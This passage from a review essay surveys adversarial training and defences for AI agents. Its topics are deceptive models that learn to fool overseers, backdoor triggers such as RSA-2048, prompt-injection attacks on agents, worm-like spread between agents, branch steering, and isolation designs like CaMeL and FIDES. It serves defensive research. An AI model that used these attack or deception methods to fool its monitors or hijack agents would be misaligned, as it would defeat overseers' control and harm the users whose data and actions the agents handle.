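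Weighting a rare situation by its probability in ordinary use understates the security risk, because an attacker who knows about the situation can cause it every time. The overseer would have to estimate how often α will occur when attackers are present.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) combines this penalty with amplification. M learns both to imitate the amplified system and to lower that system's estimate of how likely M is to cause a catastrophe. A constant penalty might stop M from becoming deceptive at all, whereas a model that is only inspected occasionally may become deceptive between inspections and already be able to hide it by the next one.

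The danger is that M learns to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe, and that its internal workings become harder to read as a result. One reader said this amounts to training the model to be deceptive. Hubinger replied that the penalty only has to work until deception would begin, which leaves developers with an ordinary overfitting problem that he thought they could solve. He was more worried about a variant in which M is trained to win the overseer's approval instead of to imitate the overseer, because that directly rewards M for fooling the person.

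Another problem is that the overseer is a person assisted by M, the model being examined, so if M has gone wrong, its help may be worthless. Hubinger suggested using an earlier version of M that developers still trust. If they have saved 1,000 versions, a person helped by the trusted one could find where the fault began in about 10 inspections by repeatedly halving the range, and developers could then retrain from just before that point. This works only if the trusted version can still recognise the fault in later versions.

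The overseer should be suspicious of M by default, even without proof that M is dangerous, as long as there is a plausible failure it can't rule out. M therefore has to be transparent enough for the overseer to rule such failures out. Hubinger thought the hardest requirement was that a capable model this transparent exists and isn't too hard to find. He gave the scheme little chance of working if no such model exists.

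### The injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested ordinary adversarial training on a small problem meant to resemble a high-stakes one. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had a language model add one sentence to a three-sentence story, and treated any injury to a character as a catastrophe. They trained a second model, a classifier, to reject sentences in which anyone got hurt. Contractors then used software that suggested which words to change to look for injuries the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on several thousand of these examples.

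Before this training, the filter was already strict enough that only about 0.003% of the sentences it let through contained an injury. Afterwards the estimate was 0.002%, with large margins of error. The time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26. The strictness barely reduced quality, since raters preferred unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time.

The costs also show that the rarity of failures does little to protect a system from people who search for them. Finding one failure of the original classifier by testing random sentences would have cost about $10,000, but a contractor using the software could find one for about $8.

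A doubling per round is the kind of progress Christiano wanted, if it continues. But one critic suspected that the first doubling was much easier than later ones would be, and Redwood later judged its first account of the project too positive for such weak results. The project also involved no decomposition, so it shows only what adversarial training with human attackers could do for one small component in 2022.

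### Agents and attackers that train together

Since then, researchers have replaced the contractors with models that learn to attack. In co-training, an attacker gets a reward when a defender misbehaves, and the defender gets a reward for staying safe and doing its task. Both keep improving, so the defender can't rely on memorising a fixed set of attacks.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, applied this to teams of three language-model agents. They first trained the attackers on about 4,000 examples of how to rewrite harmful requests, then trained attackers and team members against each other. Each team member's reward depended on both its own answer and the team's final output. Otherwise, an agent that complied with an attack could still earn a reward because the other agents answered safely.

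The table gives results for the larger of two model sizes, in teams where every agent could message every other agent. In some tests an attacker planted text in the messages between agents, and in others the attacker altered the user's instructions.

| Attack and task | Harmful final output, before and after training | Agents that behaved unsafely, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted messages, mathematics | 33.3% → 3.3% | 67.8% → 45.2% |
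| Planted messages, science | 31.3% → 7.1% | 43.7% → 29.5% |
| Planted messages, coding | 25.1% → 1.1% | 39.3% → 6.6% |
| Altered instructions, mathematics | 28.3% → 6.7% | 48.8% → 36.1% |
| Altered instructions, science | 29.3% → 11.1% | 49.0% → 28.5% |
| Altered instructions, coding | 34.9% → 14.9% | 60.9% → 40.5% |

Training protected the team's final output much better than it protected the individual agents. In the first row, almost half of the agents still behaved unsafely at some point, although the team as a whole rarely did. In a real system, an agent might send an email or delete a file before the others could correct it. In amplification, distillation could also pass on one agent's bad answer if developers train on intermediate steps.

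Training the agents as a team brought some benefit that training them separately did not. In tests where one agent had a malicious personality, Pan and colleagues report a 12% gain in robustness from joint training. This fits the idea that a group can have defences that its members lack. The training reduced accuracy by at most 3% for the smaller models and improved it slightly for the larger ones.

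However, a single guard agent with no adversarial training, which read all the messages, did almost as well. It kept the rate of harmful outputs from altered instructions between 8% and 18%, compared with 7% to 15% for the trained team. Asking each agent to check its own input was worse than doing nothing in some tests. On the mathematics task with altered instructions, it raised the rate of harmful outputs from 28% to 38%.

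The final tests used existing collections of attacks, not a new attacker trained against the finished team, so the results don't show how long a determined attacker would need to break it. *MAGIC* (2026), which co-trains one attacker and one defender, notes that work on teams, such as *AdvEvo-MARL*, focuses more on how agents are connected than on how well each resists attack by itself.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, points out that developers can reward a whole team, one agent or a single message, and that an attacker can interfere at each of those levels too. Rewarding only the final output does not directly protect the messages that lead up to it. The survey treats *MAGIC* as useful evidence about safety training, but not as a solution for large deployed teams of agents.

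### Attackers the training never met

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that defences that looked strong against fixed attacks became substantially less reliable when the attacker could revise its prompts after each failure. The defence does not adapt as the attacker learns from these failures.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how both the attacker and the agent improved during co-training. The attacker invented whole tasks for a single tool-using agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools returned. Before co-training, the attacker succeeded against the original agent 56% of the time. The fully trained attacker succeeded 93% of the time against the original agent, but only 50% of the time against the fully trained agent.

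That is a large improvement against a much stronger opponent, but the agent still fails half the time. The trained agent looked far safer on public benchmarks. Its failure rate on one broad test fell from 49% to 18%, and its score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 50 to 7. Someone who saw only those figures would underestimate how easily a trained attacker could break it.

The training did not make the agent less capable. Its accuracy at choosing and calling software functions stayed at about 66%, and its accuracy on questions that required several tools in sequence rose from 22% to 48%. This may be partly because the reward counted useful work as much as safety, so refusing everything earned little. The training also produced a more capable attacker, which did better against models it had never trained with. Its success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, rose from 12% to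 23%. Wang and colleagues left teams of agents to future work.

Two other projects tested defenders against attackers they had not trained against. *CoDeL* (2026) co-trained a defence against prompt injection, then tested it against two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence. The attacks succeeded 8% and 12% of the time, compared with 19% and 17% against the strongest other defence.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) used the most convincing design, though on a different problem, detecting organised manipulation campaigns. The researchers froze each finished detector and trained new attackers against it from several starting points. In the worst case, a detector trained against fixed attackers missed 81% of the new attacker's activity. A detector co-trained with only one type of attacker missed 64%, and one trained with the full method,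 which used a more varied set of attackers, missed 23%.

Co-training therefore seems to teach something that carries over to new attackers, provided the original ones were varied enough. The new attackers had only 100 rounds of training, so 23% is a lower limit on what an attacker trained for longer could achieve. None of these projects has yet run the same test on a team of language-model agents.

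### When the helper is the weak point

All these schemes depend on a model or group to judge whether behaviour is safe. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the judge was a larger language model, and an agent in training could earn rewards by finding actions that the judge wrongly approved. The gains on separate benchmarks suggest that the agent mostly learned real caution, but a more capable agent might find the judge's mistakes more easily.

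FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes this objection to alignment methods in general. It rates a system's ability to exploit its helper under amplification with imitation as high, because the components are copies of one another and each may be able to predict what would fool the others. But it rates the incentive to do so as low, because a component does better by avoiding questions that would make its copies fail.

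Go is especially relevant because strong Go programs already combine many calls to one network. To choose a move, the program KataGo uses its network to evaluate many possible continuations. FAR AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Letting KataGo examine more positions made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when it examined up to 10 million, far more than it needs to play better than any person.

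This is direct, discouraging evidence about combining calls. Adding search made the system somewhat more secure than the network alone, but still far from secure, and its strong play in ordinary games didn't reveal the weakness. Go programs also train by playing against themselves, which is already a form of adversarial training. A defender of amplification could reply that a search through moves is much cruder than careful people dividing up a question. FAR AI preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when their helpers are exploitable.

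Differences in strength between the overseer and the model make the problem worse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. In one, for example, a model hides a flaw in some code. They rated both sides with Elo scores, a system from chess in which an overseer rated D points below its opponent wins with probability

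1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what happens if people build up to a strong model gradually, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them, and each has to succeed. If four steps each succeed 85% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 52% of the time. In their examples, even the best choice of steps succeeded less than 52% of the time for a final model 400 points above the first overseer, and less often for stronger final models.

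Iterated amplification is a chain of this kind, but the calculation leaves out that each overseer is supposed to be a group of copies, stronger than the single model it trains. If amplification added enough strength at each round, the overseer would never fall behind. This requires the group to be better at catching deception in particular. Engels and colleagues found that skill at oversight rises with general ability at different rates in different games. In Mafia, a game of hidden identities, more capable models improved faster at detecting deception than at deceiving. In debates over factual questions, more capable models became better judges, but the debaters' ability to mislead them stayed roughly constant.

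### Triggers that nobody can produce

A model could also behave well until it encounters a condition that no adversary can create. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians published as a challenge. Checking proposed factors takes one multiplication, but nobody knew the factors when Hubinger discussed the example. An adversary might never produce the trigger, but the model could still encounter it if somebody published the factors.

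Other conditions work the same way, such as the arrival of a certain year or a proof of a famous conjecture. Hubinger's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859. At the time, an adversary could not even have shown that a proof existed.

Relaxed adversarial training is meant for these cases. The overseer can ask how M would behave if its input contained the factors, without knowing what the factors are. But to answer, the overseer has to understand M's inner workings well enough to predict what M would do in a situation M has never been in.

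Decomposition can also help by limiting what each component reads, though these proposals don't exploit this. Each factor of RSA-2048 has about 309 digits, so a component that may read only about ten words of typical English could never receive one. If a component has only 100 million possible inputs, developers can try them all, and no trigger within a single input can stay hidden. The distilled model loses this protection because it reads whole questions at once. An adversary is therefore most necessary for the distilled model, where it is also least likely to find every trigger.

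Even if a model has no special trigger, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Hubinger considered a model that has behaved acceptably n times in training and will run m more times in use, under the same conditions. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

m / (m + n + 1).

Under a cautious starting assumption about failure rates, a system that has passed a million tests without a failure has a 50% chance of failing at least once in its next million uses. To reduce that chance to 1%, developers need about 99 times as many tests as uses. Real failure rates may well be lower than the assumption implies, but an attacker would make the conditions of use different from those of the tests.

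Researchers have had some success with Christiano's idea of an adversary that changes the model's internal computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness* (2024) describes training a language model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its internal states to bring out unwanted behaviour. This training removed backdoors much more effectively, even without the trigger or a precise description of the response it would set off. It also made models harder to jailbreak, using far less computing power than an earlier method that searched for bad inputs.

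Disturbing a model's internal state can have the same effect as a trigger that the adversary could never produce, so this approach could in principle cover a backdoor triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. It works only if the adversary happens to push the model into the state that the real trigger would cause. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can check this by trying the trigger afterwards. They couldn't do so for a backdoor that a model had acquired without anybody's knowledge, because they wouldn't know the trigger.

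## Language-model agents: how attacks spread and what isolation prevents

Many AI agents already split tasks among several components and read text written by strangers. They can also send messages, edit files and spend money, so attackers have good reason to target them. Some of the strongest defences control what each component reads, which makes these agents the closest thing to a practical test of security amplification.

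### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward her other messages to a stranger. The model receives her request and the email as one continuous text, and it may obey either. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and assume a firm boundary between them, which current language models do not enforce. In December 2025, the centre warned that the problem may never be fully fixed and advised defenders to focus on limiting the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

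*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it. Of about 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The competitors had the advantage of seeing the agent's whole conversation.

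Attacks that broke the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Combining different models may therefore add little protection, because an attack that defeats the strongest will often defeat the rest.

Defences that depend on a model's own judgment have done badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two such defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. One marks part of the text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that a search process had adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

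*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker to try to extract secrets from models under nine defences. The attacker broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each response before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But software can recognise a known secret much more easily than it can tell whether a summary is accurate.

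Newer models resist attacks better but still fail against persistent attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could send it 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

### From one agent to the next

An agent's output often becomes another agent's input, so a successful injection can spread from one agent to the next. *Prompt Infection* (2024) gave an early account of injected text that copies itself through a group of agents. The first agent to read a contaminated document includes the injected instruction in its output, and each later agent does the same. This is a deliberate version of the self-copying messages that Charlie Steiner worried about in HCH.

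*AgentWorm* (2026) tested such attacks on chains of agents up to five steps long, with ten chains for each combination of conditions. It then used a model from epidemiology to project what would happen in a large network. Two numbers matter most. The first, β, is how many new infections one infected agent causes per cycle when all the others are healthy, which equals its number of contacts times the attack's success rate. The second, γ, is the share of infected agents that operators clean up per cycle. In the simplest model of this kind, the infection dies out if β is below γ. Otherwise the infected share settles at

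1 − γ/β.

Suppose each agent contacts two others per cycle, the attack works half the time, and operators clean up half the infected agents each cycle. Then the infection rate β is 1, the recovery rate γ is 0.5, and half the network stays infected. If the attack worked only 20% of the time, β would be 0.4 and the infection would disappear. A defence that makes attacks less likely to succeed can therefore prevent an epidemic, though it may not protect the first agent attacked.

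*AgentWorm* projects that 37% to 58% of agents would remain infected, depending on the model they run on, even if operators cleaned up half of them every cycle. These figures were calculated, not observed in a real network. The calculation assumes that every agent has about the same number of contacts, and it uses measurements from small samples.

### A planner that never reads the email

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to protect an assistant by splitting its work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, such as one that sends email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them.

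If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a name such as VAR1. It then has the quarantined model summarise VAR1, and the controller stores the result as VAR2. Finally, it has the controller show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so instructions hidden in either cannot reach it.

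Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. With eight categories, an attacker can choose only which of eight words the privileged model reads. For a given request, developers could test all eight, far fewer than the 100 million inputs Christiano hoped to check.

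In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a gap in this design when they introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system. Suppose the user wants to email a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and a hostile sentence there could make it return a stranger's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the stranger without having read anything hostile.

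CaMeL adds a fixed program, labels on data, and permission checks. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The interpreter in the table is the software that runs the program.

| Step | What carries it out | What a hostile email can change |
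|---|---|---|
| Write a program containing the steps below | Privileged model, which reads only the user's request | Nothing |
| Fetch the last email and label it as untrusted | Interpreter | The text of the email |
| Find Bob's address in the email | Quarantined model, which reads the email | The address it returns |
| Check that the answer has the form of an address, and label it as untrusted because it came from the email | Interpreter | Nothing |
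| Check the user's rules on who may receive email, and ask her about an unfamiliar address | Interpreter | Nothing, unless she approves a false address |
| Send the reminder, whose wording the program already contains | Email tool | Only the recipient, if a false address has passed the check |

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that forwards it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. That value could be a false address, which the permission check is meant to catch.

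The check can only enforce the rules it has, so if the attacker substitutes the address of another colleague on the trusted list, the reminder will go to the wrong person. Users also have to write and maintain the rules, and Willison fears that people who must approve many actions will start to approve everything.

The named variables work much like the pointers in meta-execution, although Willison does not make the comparison. In both designs, a component can direct work on a message without reading it. But Christiano wanted to break up a hostile message so that it would not corrupt any component. Willison lets one component read the whole message, assumes that the message may corrupt it, and limits what that component can do afterwards.

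Willison's approach requires much less of the components. Developers don't have to work out how to understand an email one word at a time, and the controller is a program, so arguments can't persuade it. But the approach treats the user's request as fully trusted, whereas Christiano wanted to protect against any input. Developers run the isolated system directly, without distilling it, so its protection remains during use.

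### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a computer security technique that dates back to at least the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a label that restricts what a system may do with it, and anything derived from that data inherits the restriction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft.

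FIDES labels data with its integrity and confidentiality. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a result counts as trusted only if everything that went into it was trusted. The confidentiality label records who may read the data. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. A result made from data with labels a and b gets the label a ⊔ b, the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both.

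FIDES treats a model that has read an untrusted email as untrusted too, and may stop it from taking consequential actions. To avoid this, FIDES can store the email in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name. If the planner needs information from the email, a quarantined model can provide it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The planner can also open the variable, so FIDES keeps much of the freedom of Christiano's original meta-execution, but the planner may then lose some of its permissions.

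Ordinary software enforces these rules, so the result does not depend on whether a model recognises an attack. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the rules switched off, some attacks worked against each design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough without permission checks.

Separating what the planner reads makes an agent more useful when developers enforce strict rules. With the rules enforced on both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with the stronger o1 model. The basic agent reads everything and so loses its permissions sooner. With the rules switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

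The technique is now moving into products. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) contrasts it with the defensive prompts and handmade lists of permitted actions that most deployed agents rely on. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for other systems, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI. In one of its scenarios, a stranger posts a request in a public software project to try to get the assistant to reveal material from a private one. Labels could stop this even if the assistant is completely fooled, because the system would not let material labeled private appear in a public comment.

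The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods slow agents down substantially and that developers lack good principles for deciding when it is safe to relax a label.

### Agents that can do less

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that an agent built on current language models can be both general-purpose and reliably secure. They suggest building narrower agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs for doing this.

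| Design | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before reading any outside data | The material those actions handle, such as the text of an email |
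| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles only references to untrusted text | The text or values behind the references |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | The values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first action, which the request determines |

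How well a fixed plan protects an agent depends on the actions in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose fixed plan is to search for files and move them. Both actions seem harmless, but an injection could lead the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public folder.

The map-reduce design comes closest to low-bandwidth oversight. Suppose a user wants all of this month's invoices sent to her accountant. One model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, and another model sends the files classified as invoices. An attacker who controls one file can get that file sent to the accountant, but cannot use it to affect how the system treats any other file.

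The restricted answers still have to be combined in a way that tolerates a few false ones. If each model instead reported the amount on its invoice, one false figure of a billion dollars would ruin the total but barely change the median of a hundred invoices. Irving's version of debate has the same requirement.

The catalogue also shows that isolation does not guarantee good answers. In the email assistant, a quarantined model that drafts a reply can include false statements or new injections aimed at the recipient's assistant, and the privileged model will send the draft without reading it.

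### Secure agents in an insecure team

Security amplification needs protection that still works when developers combine components. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that CaMeL protects individually remain secure as a team. An orchestrator agent could call a second agent that read a database and a third that sent messages. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and the researchers planted an injection in the database.

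The team leaked the applicants' details even though every agent kept to its own rules. The first two agents followed their programs exactly, but the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the injection, inside the request it sent to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user, so its privileged model read the injection and wrote a program that also emailed the details to an outsider.

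Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if a team has at least two agents, some tool returns untrusted data, and agents can pass results to one another in the usual ways, then at least one user request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan. Securing each agent separately cannot prevent this.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for communicating with each other. One carries instructions and may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data under variable names, and the receiving agent's privileged model can use the data but not read it. Data keeps its labels when it moves from one agent to another.

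The researchers tested the designs on MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents under an orchestrator. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded out of 949 attempts for each model and design.

| Model | No isolation | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
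| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Isolating each agent prevented nearly all the attacks that otherwise succeeded. The further gain from multi-CaMeL is based on only about nine attacks, but all of them crossed between agents as the theory predicted. The zero success rates are limited evidence of security because the benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the defence. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without isolation, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, since stronger attacks have broken every leading model in large tests.

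On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models write better plans, so isolation may lower completion rates less as models improve.

The guarantee covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely would need new rules. The current software can also miss some indirect ways that untrusted data affects a value. Even so, the result gives builders of decomposed systems a clear principle: text should not become more trusted just because another agent passed it on. The team here failed because a request mixed instructions with data, not because of the diffusion of responsibility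 that Srinivasan and colleagues found.

### False answers and plans that need the data

Isolation is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a privileged model plan such tasks without seeing the screen. The privileged model wrote a program with branches for whatever might appear, and a quarantined model looked at the screen and identified which case applied. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

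The researchers report that the method keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in one attempt without isolation, the isolated system completed 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on its first attempt. A user who cannot tell which of the five attempts worked would get a success rate closer to 28%.

An attacker cannot add a branch to the plan but can influence which existing branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, a deceptive advertisement could make the quarantined model report the wrong place to click, which sent the agent to the attacker's website even though the plan allowed every action.

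They tried to catch such false reports with extra models that compared the report with the screen or the web page's code. One version of this defence caught six of ten attacks and wrongly flagged four of 17 harmless tasks. Another caught five attacks and wrongly flagged three harmless tasks. Making the checks stricter would have blocked more legitimate work. As with voting, a second model that looks at the same deceptive page may make the same mistake.

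Isolation is hard to apply to some tasks because the right plan depends on the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions completes it for every possible value of the data. "Send today's schedule to my boss" is data-independent, because the same steps work whatever the schedule contains. "Complete the tasks due today on my to-do list" is not, because the list determines what the agent has to do.

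In the second case, the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds in the data, so a rule that simply separates instructions from data can't do what she wants. A program can plan for some actions in advance, such as paying a bill or booking a room, but an attacker can also choose any action it allows. Restricting answers to yes or no limits the attacker's choice but doesn't remove it. Ten such answers can select among 1,024 plans, and if one of those plans is dangerous, an attacker who controls all ten answers can select it.

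Most task failures under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Isolation also hid ordinary mistakes, even without an attacker. When one agent could not find records for the dates it had been given, it sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the orchestrator continued without detecting the substitution. William Saunders predicted this loss for components that receive little information.

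### Whether difficulty multiplies

Christiano needed each round of amplification to multiply the effort an attack requires. Foerster and colleagues come closest to describing such an effect. In their analysis, more complicated harm requires more coordinated deception. Redirecting an agent to a hostile website takes one false answer. Stealing money takes at least two consistent false answers, perhaps about the recipient and the confirmation button, and works only if the user's own task involves a payment. Stealing data works only if the plan both reads and sends data, and the attacker must corrupt both steps.

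They inferred this from the structure of the plans and did not measure the attacker's effort. Whether the effort adds up or multiplies depends largely on what the attacker can observe. Suppose each false answer takes about 100 attempts to produce. If the attacker can tell when each one works, two answers take about 200 attempts and five about 500. If the attacker learns only whether they all worked at once, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, two take about 10,000 attempts and five about ten billion.

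The available evidence suggests that deceiving an agent at several steps takes at most the sum of the effort needed for each step. Foerster and colleagues expect that one of their attacks could cover several steps by repeating the one-step version. A trick that works on a routine step may work every time the plan repeats that step, so deceiving the agent five times could take little more effort than deceiving it once.

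None of these experiments varied the number of levels in a system and measured how much harder it became to attack. MultiAgentDojo has two levels, an orchestrator and the agents it calls. *AgentWorm* used chains of up to five agents, but measured only whether an attack would spread along them.

The defences that worked best made certain actions impossible for an attacker, regardless of effort, but left others nearly as easy as before. Christiano described a different kind of improvement, in which each round multiplies the difficulty of an attack. Applying the same isolation twice adds nothing, because a quarantined model still has to read the email and the same sentence will still fool it. To multiply the difficulty, each round would have to make that model harder to fool. Developers could test this by dividing a hostile email among several quarantined models, allowing each only a restricted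 answer, and measuring how the time to find a working attack changes as the pieces get smaller. The map-reduce design already divides its input this way, with whole documents as the pieces, but none of these studies measured the effect of using paragraphs, sentences or words instead.
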